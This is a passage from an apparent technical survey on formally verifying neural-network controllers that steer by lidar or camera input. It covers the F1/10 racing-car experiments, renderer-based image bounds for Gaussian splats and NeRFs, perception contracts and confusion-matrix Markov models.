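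Analyzing the network takes longer. For a network with two hidden layers of 40 neurons, finding the possible on-off patterns took about two minutes per region, averaged over eight regions. At that rate, 142,487 regions would take about 205 days, though smaller regions tend to allow fewer patterns. The largest network in the transition checks had 182 neurons, and one check took about three minutes after three and a half hours of preparation for a single region. The experiments time these steps separately and do not produce a complete safe set for any robot. The method also assumes that every lidar reading is exact, with uncertainty left for future work.

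### A racing car that turns a corner

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, let the heading change and then tested the result on a physical F1/10, a one-tenth-scale racing car. The car drives through corridors that form a square, so every turn is a 90° right turn. The state consists of the car's position, speed and heading. The throttle is constant, with a top speed of about 2.4 m/s, and an end-to-end network steers by up to 15° either way, ten times per second.

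Formulas like the two above give the scan. In the worst case, inside the turn, a ray can hit any of four walls, and comparing its direction with the directions of the corners determines which one. The car's lidar delivers 1,081 rays, of which the researchers used 21, 41 or 61. They set the maximum range at 5 m because their lidar was unreliable beyond that.

They trained the networks in simulation by reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error to get a higher score. The controller gained points for each step without a crash and lost points for sharp steering outside the turns. They included the steering penalty partly because smooth controllers are easier to verify. The training algorithms were DDPG and TD3, and the networks had two hidden layers of 64 or 128 neurons.

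The researchers set out to prove that a car starting anywhere in a 20 cm range in the middle of the corridor stays at least 0.3 m from the walls for 7 seconds, which is long enough to get round one turn. The tool Verisig rewrites the network as a hybrid system, which combines continuous change with switches between modes, and joins it to a model of the car and the lidar formulas. A second tool, Flow*, then encloses the reachable states using polynomials with error margins. To keep the margins small, the researchers cut the starting range into 0.5 cm pieces, or 0.2 or 0.1 cm pieces if the proof failed.

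With 21 lidar rays, Verisig proved the property for seven of the twelve controllers, and each piece took between one and two and a half hours. With 41 rays, a piece took over three hours. Verisig handled one of two controllers at that setting, but 2 of the 100 pieces had not finished after 24 hours. With 61 rays, it finished neither controller.

The verifier spent only about a tenth of this time on the network and most of the rest on the car and the lidar formulas. Ivanov and colleagues warn that the work grows exponentially with the number of rays, since each ray near a corner may hit either of two walls. In the runs that finished, the verifier had to follow only 1.2 to 2.8 combinations of walls on average. The narrow starting pieces probably kept that number down, but they also meant there were many more pieces to verify.

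### The same car in a real corridor

The real corridor had the dimensions on the map, and nothing in it moved, so two parts of the assumption held. But it had reflective surfaces. A beam that glances off one may not return to the sensor, which then reports open space in that direction. The 30° ray in the example would read 5 m instead of 1.5 m. A controller that has learned to turn at openings can respond to this as if it were the start of a side corridor.

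The researchers first covered most of the reflective surfaces and ran each of the twelve 21-ray controllers ten times. The car hit a wall in 11 of the 120 runs, or 9%. The researchers attribute these crashes to lidar faults they could not eliminate. In the unmodified corridor, the car crashed in 44 of 120 runs, or 37%. Controllers trained with TD3 were safe in 54 of their 60 runs there, and those trained with DDPG in 22 of 60.

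Sorting the runs by whether Verisig had proved the controller safe gives a less expected picture:

| Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, unmodified |
|---|---|---|
| 7 verified | 64 of 70 (91%) | 47 of 70 (67%) |
| 5 not verified | 45 of 50 (90%) | 29 of 50 (58%) |

If the model had been right, none of the verified controllers would have crashed. With the surfaces covered, the verified controllers crashed about as often as the unverified ones. This comparison supports the claim that the lidar formulas are fairly accurate when few beams go astray, which is narrower than the paper's claim that verification is strongly correlated with safe performance in this setting. In the unmodified corridor, the small advantage of the verified controllers comes from the training algorithm, since five of the seven were trained with TD3. Among the controllers trained with DDPG, the two verified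 ones were safe in 2 of 20 runs and the four unverified ones in 20 of 40. One verified controller crashed in all ten of its runs.

How finely the researchers had to divide the starting range may be more informative than whether verification succeeded. Verisig verified the five TD3 controllers using 0.5 cm pieces, and these controllers were safe in 45 of 50 unmodified runs. The two verified DDPG controllers needed 0.2 cm pieces, which suggests that small changes in the scan have large effects on their steering. However, there are too few controllers to separate this from the effect of the training algorithm.

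The faults were easy to imitate in simulation. When the researchers removed five rays around the turn, the controller that had crashed in all ten real runs was safe in 24% of simulated runs, and two controllers that had each been safe in nine of ten real runs were safe in 75% and 83%. Neither algorithm produced a controller that could withstand such faults.

### Putting the faults into the model

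Later work keeps the map and adds a model of lidar errors. In *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022), Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues simulated six controllers for the same car with three versions of the lidar. The first computes the scan from the map and adds a little noise. The second drops five randomly chosen rays out of 21 for the whole run, although real reflections come and go as the car moves. The third is a GAN trained on the real scans from the racing-car study.

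They simulated 50,000 runs for each controller and lidar, and recorded how far the car fell short of its required distance from the walls. A negative shortfall means the car kept more than the required distance. From these runs they computed a limit on the shortfall that, with 95% confidence, holds for at least 90% of runs.

With map-based scans, the limit was negative for all six controllers, so all six passed. With dropped rays or GAN scans, it was positive for all six. Map-based scans were also a poor basis for choosing a controller, because the best one on them, with a limit of −0.09 m, was the worst on GAN scans, at 0.12 m. The best controller on GAN scans, at 0.05 m, ranked fifth on map-based scans.

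The GAN was also the most realistic of the three. Cleaveland and colleagues compared the steering commands that each version produced on the straight part of the corridor with those from real scans. The GAN's commands were closest for every controller. Commands from scans with randomly dropped rays were hardly closer than those from the plain map, and for some controllers they were farther away. But these results are statistical, so they do not prove that any particular start is safe. An attempt to derive the risk under the GAN from the risk with dropped rays gave limits 12 to 21 times as high as the simulated ones.

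Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, proved safety with faults included. They argue that a generative network is poorly suited to modeling these faults because its output is continuous. If a ray can read either 1.5 m or 5 m, the network must also produce the values in between, which the sensor never returns but the verifier has to cover. They instead trained a classifier that takes the car's position, its heading and the scan computed from the map, and selects either the computed value or the maximum range for each ray. A second small network, the denoiser, turns faulty scans back into clean ones before they reach the original controller.

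Verisig proved that, with 21 rays, a car starting in the 20 cm range gets safely round the turn. The proof had 8,236 pieces, which took about three hours each, or 2.8 years of processor time in total. Where the classifier's decision was uncertain, the verifier had to follow both outcomes, which produced about seven branches per piece.

Whether the proof applies to the real corridor depends on the classifier. The version in the proof classified every ray correctly in 87% of its training scans, and the researchers had too few recordings to set any aside for testing. The controller's command on a modelled scan was usually close to its command on the real one, but sometimes differed by the full steering range of 30°. Under the matching-actions condition for generative models, a proof would then have to tolerate any steering command. The denoiser might reduce this difference. Without the denoiser,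 the simulation also made the car look slightly too safe. The controller that had crashed in all ten real runs got through in 29% of simulated ones, and if that were the true rate, the chance of ten crashes in a row would be about 3%. Waite and colleagues leave a physical test of the verified system for future work.

### Obstacles that are not on the map

These fault models address the part of the assumption that concerns surfaces. *Case Study* (Yang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) handles obstacles missing from the map by verifying while the robot drives. A simulated TurtleBot compares its lidar scan with the map to estimate its position and heading, and the neural network receives only this estimate. If the lidar detects an unmapped obstacle, the program adds it to the unsafe set. Every 0.2 seconds, the program computes the reachable set, which covers everywhere the network could take the robot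 over the next few steps. If this set touches the obstacle, a backup controller takes over and steers around it.

This removes the scan from the proof, so rays that switch walls no longer complicate it. But the analysis treats the estimated position as exact, which sets the perception error that the earlier sections tried to bound to zero. It also relies on the lidar to detect the obstacle, which a reflective surface can prevent, and on the backup controller, which Yang and colleagues assume is safe. Looking 30 steps ahead instead of 10 raised the backup controller's share of the driving time from 27% to 32%, partly because the reachable set grows looser with every step.

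### Dense three-dimensional point clouds

All these lidars scan a single plane. A lidar on a road vehicle typically scans many stacked planes, and one with 64 beams and 1,000 readings per turn would produce 64,000 points. If engineers divided space as Sun and colleagues divide the floor, they would need a dividing plane for each pairing of a ray with an obstacle edge. With 12 edges, that makes 768,000 planes, which could divide space into as many as 8 × 10¹⁶ regions. Networks that process point clouds are also larger and more complicated than the racing car's. According to Mitra and colleagues, Verisig's racing-car proofs had not, as of 2025, been extended even to the convolutional networks common in image processing.

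Verifiers can analyse point-cloud networks in isolation, without a control loop. *3DVerifier* (Mu and Ruan, 2022) computes guaranteed bounds on the output of PointNet, a standard network for classifying objects from point clouds, when its input changes slightly. This is difficult because part of the network multiplies computed values together, so the method encloses the products between linear bounds. The resulting robustness proof applies around one recorded cloud and has the same limits as a pixel-robustness proof around one image. Non-exhaustive searches of preprints found no closed-loop proof for a neural network that reads a dense three-dimensional cloud, but one may exist.

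## Known environments: computing camera images from a scene model

A lidar reading depends mainly on where the surfaces are, but a camera pixel also depends on their colours and on the light. For a camera, the known-environment assumption therefore has to cover appearance as well as geometry. Given both, a program called a renderer can compute the image at any camera position. But a reachable set contains infinitely many positions, so for a proof the verifier needs a set that contains every image the camera could record from any of them.

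### One edge in two columns

The usual camera model is the pinhole, in which all light enters through a single point. Take a point in the scene that lies X metres to the side of the camera's axis, Y metres above it and Z metres ahead. It appears in the image at

column = ℓ X / Z

row = ℓ Y / Z

counted from the centre of the image, where ℓ is the focal length measured in pixels.

Suppose ℓ = 500 and the camera records the vertical edge of a door frame as a dark line, one pixel wide, on a light wall. The edge is 1 m to the side, at a depth between 9.9 and 10.1 m. The line falls between 500/10.1 = 49.5 and 500/9.9 = 50.5, so it is in column 49 or column 50, and only two images are possible.

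The simplest enclosure gives each pixel its own range, which makes every pixel in both columns uncertain. If the line is 100 pixels tall, 200 pixels are uncertain and the resulting box has 2²⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, corners. Two of those corners are real images. Another is a wall with no line, so a proof about a controller that steers by the door frame would also have to cover an image without the frame.

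Moving the camera forward or backward causes the least difficulty here. A sideways shift of 10 cm moves the line by 5 columns, and a turn of 1° moves it by almost 9. The effect of a turn also doesn't shrink with distance, so uncertainty about heading loosens the bounds even for distant objects.

### A runway written as a neural network

The box is loose because it drops the link between the camera's position and the pixels. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) keeps the link by writing the camera as a neural network and joining it to the controller, much as others do with a learned image generator. The camera network needs no training because its weights encode where the edges of each pixel lie, which depends only on the camera.

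The aircraft approaches a runway 40 m wide and 3,000 m long. Its camera produces a 16 × 16 image in which a pixel is 1 if either of the runway's two side lines passes through it and 0 otherwise.

Verifiers accept ReLU networks, which can compute only piecewise-linear functions, but the pinhole formula divides by depth. Santa Cruz and Shoukry remove the division by changing the state variables. They replace the aircraft's distance, altitude and pitch with five numbers: the image coordinates of a runway line's two end points, (ζ₁, ζ₂) and (ζ₃, ζ₄), and ζ₅ = ζ₁ζ₄ − ζ₂ζ₃.

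A line that passes through a pixel crosses at least one of the pixel's four sides. Two segments cross when the ends of each lie on opposite sides of the other, and which side an end lies on is the sign of an expression that is linear in the five numbers. To compare signs, the network uses the fact that a and b have the same sign exactly when

|a + b| − |a| − |b| = 0

An absolute value takes two ReLUs, as in the earlier toy network. The whole test needs 68 neurons per pixel for each line, or 34,816 for both lines, compared with 256 in the controller.

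The verification then has two parts. First, a program divides the space of image coordinates into 4,096 cubes and uses the dynamics to work out how much the command may vary within a cube before the aircraft could reach an unsafe state. Then a network verifier checks that the command doesn't vary by more than that. The first part took up to two hours for each limit tried. The second averaged 76 seconds per cube, or about 86 hours for all 4,096.

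The analysis shows only that the aircraft avoids one unsafe combination of distance, altitude and pitch over 20 steps of 0.1 s, which is 50 m of flight at its speed of 25 m/s.

Santa Cruz and Shoukry's network can't match the pinhole camera everywhere, although they write that it produces the same images. The output of a ReLU network changes continuously, while a pixel in their camera jumps from 0 to 1 when the line enters it. Strictly, then, the proof applies to a camera whose pixels change gradually between 0 and 1. They also acknowledge that a piecewise linear model may not capture real image formation exactly, and that the method can't yet handle image noise.

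### Regions with identical images

The jumps can also be useful, because the image doesn't change between them. Habeeb P, Deka and colleagues base a proof on this in *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*. Their scenes consist of coloured triangles, and a drone flies through them with its camera always pointing in the same direction.

Their renderer assigns each corner of a triangle to a pixel and colours the image from those assignments. The image therefore stays the same as long as every corner stays in its pixel. A corner is in column k when k ≤ ℓX/Z < k + 1, and multiplying by the depth gives

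kZ ≤ ℓX < (k + 1)Z

Since the camera doesn't turn, X and Z are linear in its position. The positions with the same image therefore form a polyhedron, a shape with flat faces that standard software can cut, move and intersect. The program proceeds as follows:

1. It picks a position in the starting region, computes the polyhedron of positions with the same image, removes it and repeats until nothing is left.
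2. It renders one image for each polyhedron and runs the network on it. Every position in the polyhedron gets the resulting command.
3. It moves the polyhedron by the distance the drone flies in one control period and checks whether the volume swept out touches a triangle.
4. It cuts up the moved polyhedron in the same way and continues until the drone has passed a target plane or hit something.

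The program only has to run the network, without computing bounds on its outputs, so the network can have any size or architecture. The procedure also uses no over-approximation. The theorem states that it returns "safe" exactly when every run is safe, provided that the drone always makes some minimum progress towards the target.

The drawback is the number of polyhedra. With ℓ = 500, a pixel is 2 cm wide at a depth of 10 m, so each corner at that depth adds a boundary every 2 cm in both directions. If the scene has 100 such corners, the boundaries lie 0.2 mm apart on average, and one square metre facing the scene contains about 25 million regions, which every control step divides further.

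A second version therefore groups regions that lead to the same command and moves the smallest convex shape that contains them. This helps when the network chooses among a few directions, since many images then produce the same command. The convex shape includes positions the drone can't reach, so if it hits an obstacle, the program traces the collision back to check whether any real starting position leads to it. The test scenes had up to 800 triangle edges, and the largest took about an hour.

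*Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* (2024), by four of the same five authors, uses an approximation instead of an exact method. For a whole region of camera positions, it computes the range of colours each pixel can take by finding which triangles could be in front at that pixel. A network verifier must then handle every image within these ranges, including combinations of pixel colours that no position in the region could produce. If the result is inconclusive, the region can be split. The method allows the camera to change position but not to turn.

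### Bounding one object at a time

In both triangle methods the camera moves and the scene stays still. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) covers a fixed camera and moving objects. The method divides the image into layers, one per object, and describes how each layer turns or shifts as the state changes.

Acrobot, one of their test systems, is an arm with two links. The picture of the first link rotates about a fixed pivot. The picture of the second link rotates by its own angle and shifts with the end of the first.

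Alpha-blending puts the layers back together. Each layer has a mask α, which is 1 at a pixel that the object covers, 0 where the object is absent and something in between at its border. A pixel with background colour y₀ and object colour y₁ becomes

y = (1 − α) y₀ + α y₁

and further objects go on top in the same way.

Suppose the background is 1 (white), the object is 0.5 (grey) and the mask α lies between 0.4 and 0.6 because the arm's angle is uncertain. Then y = 0.5α + (1 − α) = 1 − 0.5α, which lies in [0.7, 0.8]. Interval arithmetic on the first expression treats the two appearances of α as separate numbers and gives [0.6, 0.9].

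To avoid this loss, Estornell and colleagues bound each pixel of each layer by linear functions of the object's angle or shift. The tool DeepG fits these functions to sampled transformations, then moves them far enough apart to guarantee that the pixel's value always lies between them. A second tool, CROWN, propagates the linear bounds through the blending, the controller and the dynamics. This produces a box containing all possible next states, which is the starting point for the next step.

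The tests used colour images of up to 100 × 100 pixels from three standard control problems: the pole on a cart, the pendulum and Acrobot. At the largest size, bounding the images for one time step took 4 seconds for the pendulum, 17 for the cart and 26 for Acrobot. The reachable sets stayed informative for several steps and then loosened, fastest for Acrobot's second link. Larger images tended to give looser bounds, but each image size had its own controller, so the controllers may be the cause. The experiments show reachable sets but don't prove that a controller reaches its goal. Geng and colleagues proved this for the cart and the pendulum with a learned image generator.

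The method assumes that the layers and the rule for moving each one are known. This works for a flat drawing, but a real car shows its side when it turns a corner, and rotating or shifting a picture of its front can't produce that view. Estornell and colleagues note that using the method outside simulation would need further guarantees.

### Scenes made of coloured blobs

A person has to draw these triangles and layers, and the result looks little like a photograph. A program can instead learn a Gaussian splat scene from photographs. The scene consists of many soft-edged, partly transparent blobs in space. Each blob i has a centre, a covariance matrix that sets its size and shape, an opacity oᵢ and a colour cᵢ.

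*ReMoSPLAT* (2025), a paper on controlling a robot arm in such a scene, summarises how a program fits the blobs to the photographs. The program matches features across the photographs to recover a rough point cloud, and places a blob at each point. It then renders the scene, compares the result with the photographs and adjusts the blobs step by step to reduce the differences.

Rendering is a fixed formula, so only the scene is learned. For each pixel, the renderer does the following:

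1. It expresses each blob's position relative to the camera.
2. It projects the blob onto the image, where it becomes a soft ellipse with centre μᵢ and a 2 × 2 covariance matrix Σᵢ.
3. It computes the blob's effective opacity at the pixel u, which is aᵢ = oᵢ exp(−½ (u − μᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (u − μᵢ)).
4. It sorts the blobs by depth and blends their colours, so that each blob dims everything behind it.

*Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) computes a lowest and a highest colour for each pixel that hold for every camera position and direction in a given range. CROWN bounds the additions, multiplications and exponentials, but the inverse in step 3 and the sorting in step 4 needed new methods.

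The textbook formula for a matrix inverse divides by the determinant, and if the determinant may be close to zero, the bounds become enormous. Li and colleagues use a series around a reference matrix instead. For ordinary numbers near 1, it reads

1/(1 + δ) = 1 − δ + δ² − δ³ + …

If δ is at most 0.2 in size and the program stops after δ², the error is at most 0.2³/(1 − 0.2) = 0.01. Including more terms reduces this bound. The series requires |δ| < 1, so the program splits the range of cameras when that range is too wide. In an example with 2 × 2 matrices, the bounds had a total width of 1.22 with the textbook formula and 0.70 with the series. Sampling found a spread of 0.66.

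Long, thin blobs still lead to loose bounds. For one such blob, the entries of the covariance matrix were uncertain by about 1% at most, but the first entry of the inverse ranged from 38 to 52. Li and colleagues retrained a scene with a penalty on thin blobs and got much tighter bounds. This retraining changes the scene to make it easier to verify, so an engineer has to check that it still matches the photographs.

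Sorting fails for a different reason, which the follow-up paper *Abstract Rendering* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates with two white blobs. Their effective opacities are 0.8 and 0.5. The second is always 1 m behind the first, whose depth is uncertain by 1 m either way. The pixel's brightness is therefore always 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. But the two depth ranges overlap, so a program that bounds each place in the sorted list separately has to allow either blob in either place. Interval arithmetic then gives a brightness between 0.6 and 1.2, where 1 is white.

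The remedy is to compare the blobs in pairs and never sort them:

colour = Σᵢ cᵢ aᵢ Πⱼ (1 − aⱼ [dⱼ < dᵢ])

The bracket is 1 if blob j is nearer than blob i, and 0 otherwise. The formula gives the same colour as sorting for any single camera. For a range of cameras it gives better bounds, because the two white blobs always differ in depth by 1 m, which makes both brackets certain. The formula compares every pair of blobs, so the program processes the image in small tiles to fit into memory.

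### How tight the bounds are

Li and colleagues prove that no camera in the range can produce a pixel outside its bounds. They measure the width of a pixel's bounds as the distance between its lowest and highest colours. This width is 0 for a pixel that is known exactly and √3 (about 1.73) for one that could be anything from black to white. The last column of the table shows the average width they found by rendering images from random cameras, a method that can only underestimate the true average.

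| Scene | Blobs | Camera uncertainty | Image | Time | Average width, bounds | Average width, samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree stump | 751,000 | 0.002 m in each direction | 200 × 200 | 10 min | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Garden | 524,000 | 0.05 m in one direction | 100 × 100 | 5 min | 1.10 | 0.08 |
| Airport | 878,000 | 0.001 rad about one axis | 160 × 160 | 20 min | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Street with pines | 113,000 | 2 m in one direction | 72 × 72 | 4 min | 0.27 | 0.06 |
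| Toy bulldozer | 57,000 | 0.1 rad about one axis | 80 × 80 | 22 min | 0.51 | 0.22 |

Only the stump and garden scenes come from photographs of real places. In the garden scene, moving the camera by 5 cm makes the value of the average pixel uncertain over almost two thirds of its full range. This would leave a controller with almost no usable information, although the sampled images barely differ.

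Splitting the range of cameras into more parts tightens the bounds slowly. For the street with a 10 m range, going from 100 parts to 200 lowered the average width of the bounds from 0.47 to 0.41 and raised the time from 48 to 82 minutes.

Li and colleagues also compared their program with the interval images for triangle scenes, after converting those scenes to blobs, and found it up to about 14 times faster. They write in the abstract that it preserves precision, which fits the results for the smallest camera ranges better than those for larger ones. On the street scene, with the range doubled from 0.01 to 0.02 m, the average width was 0.24 for their program and 0.05 for interval images.

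Ji and colleagues extend the approach to neural radiance fields (NeRFs), in which a network returns the colour and density at any point in space and the renderer adds up the points along each ray. The order of points along a ray never changes. The program can therefore work from back to front, using each point's opacity a and colour c in a single step:

colour ← a c + (1 − a) colour

In an example with five points, this gave a brightness between 0.826 and 0.926. The ordinary formula gave 0.780 to 1.029, and sampling gave 0.831 to 0.922.

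The paper's abstract mentions an over-approximation error of up to 3%, but its results vary far more. For a chair rendered with a NeRF, the average width equals the sampled average width, while for the street with pines rendered with blobs, the average width is 0.27 and the sampled one is 0.06.

### Checking accuracy, not just constancy

Placing a renderer in front of the network makes the true camera position an input. A verifier can then bound the accuracy of a perception map, which pixel-robustness proofs can't do. Ji and colleagues use this approach on a network that estimates an object's position. They divide a range of camera positions into small intervals and check whether the estimate stays within 20% of the true value throughout each interval. They also test a classifier as the camera circles an object, and a detector that must find the object with enough confidence.

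| Network and object | Scene | Camera range | Intervals correct in samples | Intervals certified | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, aeroplane | Blobs | Full circle | 96.0% | 74.5% | 19 h |
| Classifier, truck | Blobs | Full circle | 71.8% | 31.9% | 16 h |
| Position, aeroplane | Blobs | 6 m | 52.4% | 23.3% | 6 h |
| Position, truck | NeRF | 2 m | 75.1% | 70.0% | 0.9 h |
| Detector, truck | NeRF | 1.5 m | 100.0% | 71.0% | 1.1 h |

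In each interval certified for the position network, the perception error has a proven bound at every camera position, given the scene, with no need to assume a slope between samples. The barrier functions and tubes described earlier could use this bound directly, but they need one at every state the system may visit. Here the estimate of the aeroplane's position is certified in fewer than a quarter of the intervals. Much of the shortfall comes from the network, which was wrong somewhere in almost half of all the intervals.

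Computing time is a more serious obstacle. The classifier's circle is divided into 62,832 intervals, each about 4 mm long at the camera's distance of 40 m, and the camera's height and distance stay fixed. If a second variable also varied and had to be divided into only 1,000 parts, the 19 hours would become 2.2 years at the same speed. Both papers leave the closed loop to future work, and Ji and colleagues describe the pipeline they certify as open-loop, with no controller and no motion in response to the image.

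### Reconstruction error

The modelling error in a drawn scene is whatever the person who drew it got wrong or left out, while in a scene learned from photographs it is the reconstruction error. The theorems cover every image the renderer can produce from the blobs, but Ji and colleagues state as a limitation that the analysis is correct only if the reconstruction accurately represents reality.

The blobs in such a scene have to match every photograph at once, so neighbouring views constrain each other. This is an advantage over the generative sensor models, which learn a separate mapping from states to pixels. The constraint is weakest where there are few photographs, for example behind a parked vehicle or at a height where nobody held the camera.

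If each rendered pixel were within η of the real one at every position, a proof could widen all its bounds by η and hold for the real camera. The photographs show the error only at the positions where they were taken, so η is hard to establish for the same reason as the slope bound, because it must also hold between samples. η would also have to be small. For the taxiing network, no proof could succeed with η = 0.028, since Julian and colleagues found pixel changes of that size that steer the aircraft off the runway. Comparing the controller's commands on rendered and real images, as for generative models, is less demanding, but it also needs a limit that holds between samples.

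Reconstruction methods can at least estimate where the error is likely to be large. *Evidential Neural Radiance Fields* (2026) estimates the uncertainty in a reconstructed scene that comes from noise in the photographs and, separately, the uncertainty that comes from having too few of them. It computes both at points in space and then for each pixel. An engineer could use the second estimate to decide where to take more pictures. But both estimates are probabilistic and rely on independence assumptions, so they can't serve as η.

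Some of the error comes from a deliberate simplification. Splat scenes normally let a blob's colour vary with the viewing direction to reproduce gloss and reflections, but Ji and colleagues give each blob a single colour. On a wet runway, where the bright patches move with the camera, their scene would be wrong, and more photographs couldn't correct it.

### Lens, light and traffic

A real lens distorts the image in a way the pinhole model leaves out. A common correction multiplies a point's distance from the image centre by 1 + k r², where r is that distance divided by ℓ. With k = −0.1, a point 300 columns from the centre moves inward by almost 11 columns, much more than the one-column uncertainty in the door-frame example. Engineers can measure k and add the formula to the renderer. They also have to measure ℓ, because a 1% error in ℓ moves the same point by 3 columns.

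Automatic exposure is harder to model because the camera brightens or darkens the whole image in response to what is in view. If the gain can vary by 10% either way, a pixel value of 0.5 can range from 0.45 to 0.55. All pixels share the same gain, so a method with linear bounds can treat it as one more input, while a box, which gives each pixel its own interval, lets the pixels vary independently. Estornell and colleagues include a brightness factor and an offset in their image transformations but leave both out of their tests.

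A proof can cover changes in the scene itself if their ranges are specified. Li and colleagues let the trees in the pine street vary in colour, opacity or position (by up to 1 m), and bounded all the resulting images. The environment then has to be known only to within those ranges.

Shadows don't fit this scheme well. In a scene learned from photographs, a shadow is just dark colour on the blobs of the ground, so moving a tree leaves its shadow behind. Shadows also move with the sun while the objects stay still. A hangar 20 m high casts a shadow 20 m long when the sun is at 45° and 55 m long when it is at 20°. Colour ranges could cover this change by letting each blob on that stretch of ground be sunlit or shaded, but the bounds would then include every combination of sunlit and shaded blobs. The renderer would have to take the sun's elevation as an input, as the learned model of Akinwande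 and colleagues does.

Moving objects cause two problems. People who walk through the scene while someone photographs it can leave ghostly blobs in the model that later camera images will not contain. A vehicle that arrives afterwards is missing from the model, so a proof about the empty runway does not cover images that show the vehicle. Engineers who know the vehicle's shape and colours can add it as an object with an uncertain position, but each new variable multiplies the number of intervals.

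Habeeb P and colleagues argue that results from synthetic scenes transfer well to real ones, citing track tests by Fremont and others. Of the behaviours that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and of those that were safe in simulation, 93.3% stayed safe. The second figure is the one that matters for a proof, and it means that about one in fifteen behaviours that were safe in simulation was unsafe on the track. The tests also covered individual runs, not verified controllers. The camera methods above have been tried only on drawn, simulated or reconstructed scenes, so they do not yet have a physical test comparable to the racing car's 240 runs in a real corridor.

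## Bounding perception error from samples instead of modelling the sensor

Renderers, floor plans and generative models help an engineer work out what the sensor delivers at a given state, but a safety proof requires only the set of estimates the perception map may return there, and engineers can sample those estimates. Dean and colleagues sampled them but relied on smoothness to cover the states in between. Statistical methods instead treat the recorded pairs of true and estimated values as a random sample, so their bounds can hold even if the error jumps from one state to the next.

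### Perception contracts

A perception contract assigns a set E(x) of permitted estimates to each state x. Let I be a set of safe states that the system should never leave. The contract carries two obligations, which Mitra and colleagues call correctness and conformance:

- Correctness: for every x in I and every estimate x̂ in E(x), the next state f(x, π(x̂)) is also in I.
- Conformance: for every x in I and all conditions ξ, the estimate p(q(x, ξ)) is in E(x).

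Conformance and correctness together imply safety. If the current state x is in I, conformance puts the real perception system's estimate in E(x), and correctness then keeps the next state in I. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the system stays in I.

In the earlier one-variable system with k = 0.5 and no disturbances, the next state is x − 0.5x̂, and the system must stay within 2 m of zero. At x = 0, any estimate between −4 and 4 m keeps it there. At x = 2 m, the estimate can be anything from 0 to 8 m. A single error bound for all states could be no larger than 2 m, because at x = 2 m an estimate below zero takes the system out of the allowed range. The contract allows errors of up to 4 m at x = 0, and up to 6 m at the edge if the estimate overstates the distance from zero.

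The correctness condition involves only the dynamics, the controller and E(x), so tools for state-based proofs can check it. Engineers cannot prove conformance this way, because no formula specifies which images the camera could record at a state. They can only test it on recorded pairs.

### A contract built from the safety requirement

Hsieh and colleagues build contracts that are correct by construction:

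1. They divide the states into cells, record images in each cell, and fit a linear function from the true values to the estimates. This captures any steady bias.
2. A solver finds the smallest distance from the fitted value to an estimate that would break the safety requirement. The permitted set is a ball around the fitted value, with a radius just below that distance.
3. They insert the contract into the C code of the controller and the vehicle model, and check the result with CBMC, a program verifier.
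4. They count how many new test images give an estimate inside the ball. They call this share the precision.

The safety requirement, not the spread of the data, determines the size of the ball. A poor perception map therefore lowers the precision but doesn't make the contract unsafe.

Their main test was a simulated electric car that uses LaneNet to stay in a 4 m wide lane. They covered positions within 1.2 m of the lane's centre and headings within 15° of its direction, on three types of road by day and at dawn. They required that the combined position and heading error never grow. With 160 cells, several reached a precision above 90%.

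The precision was close to zero in the middle of the lane, where the car is safest, because the requirement allows almost no error there. In the one-variable system, if the distance to zero must never grow, the permitted estimates at a positive x run from 0 to 4x, and at x = 0 the estimate must be exactly zero. Hsieh and colleagues then tried a weaker requirement, that the error stay below a fixed limit. This removed the low precision in the middle of the lane, but not in two corners of the grid, where the car is off-centre and in real danger. A farm robot that steers between rows of corn or tobacco showed the same pattern as the car under the original type of requirement.

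If each cell has at least 300 test images, its true precision is at most 0.062 below its measured precision, with 90% confidence. That confidence applies to each cell separately. For all 160 cells at once, the same inequality gives a margin of 0.11.

Mitra and colleagues report that Astorga and others (2023) also compute contracts that always satisfy correctness and fit as much of the data as possible. Engineers can also use contracts to find the conditions under which a system is safe, by starting with a wide range of conditions and shrinking it until a contract meets both obligations. One team did this for automated landing and obtained ranges of ambient light and sun angle.

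### Confusion matrices as transition probabilities

A contract either permits an estimate or forbids it. Păsăreanu and others (2023) instead record how often each estimate occurs, in a method for the taxiing aircraft that Mitra and colleagues describe. They divide the state into classes and compute a confusion matrix, a table that shows how often the network reports each class when another is the true one. The following invented matrix has two classes:

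| True position | Network reports "centre" | Network reports "side" |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 98% | 2% |
| Side | 5% | 95% |

Suppose a report of "side" makes the aircraft switch bands, while a report of "centre" makes it carry on as before. At the centre, the report is wrong with probability 0.02, and the aircraft then moves to the side. At the side, a correct report brings it back to the centre, but the report is wrong with probability 0.05, and the aircraft then rolls off the runway. These error rates are the transition probabilities of a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one.

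A probabilistic model checker, such as PRISM or STORM, then computes the chance that the aircraft ever leaves the runway. In the example, a step from the centre to the side followed by a wrong report has a probability of 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. An aircraft that starts at the centre has a 20.8% chance of leaving the runway within 238 steps.

Since the percentages come from a finite sample, Păsăreanu and others also compute confidence intervals for them, so the answer is a range of probabilities. They add run-time guards that reject images on which the network is likely to misbehave. For object detectors, other researchers split the matrix by distance, because distance may affect how well a detector performs. The tool PACTI works in the opposite direction. It starts with a requirement on the whole system and a contract for the controller, and derives what the perception map must achieve, including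 how often it may fail.

The chain draws a fresh report at every step, using only the true class. Real errors tend to persist, as when the taxiing aircraft followed a painted stripe. Suppose the aircraft leaves the runway after two wrong reports in a row, and each report has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance of two in a row is 0.25%. If the same stripe causes both, the chance can be as high as 5%, even though the confusion matrix is the same.

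### From one frame to a whole run

Suppose a bound on the perception error fails with probability 0.001 at each step. A run of 238 steps lasts about 12 seconds at 20 updates per second. The union bound states that the chance of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the separate chances:

238 × 0.001 = 23.8%

If the steps were independent, the chance would be

1 − 0.999²³⁸ = 21.2%

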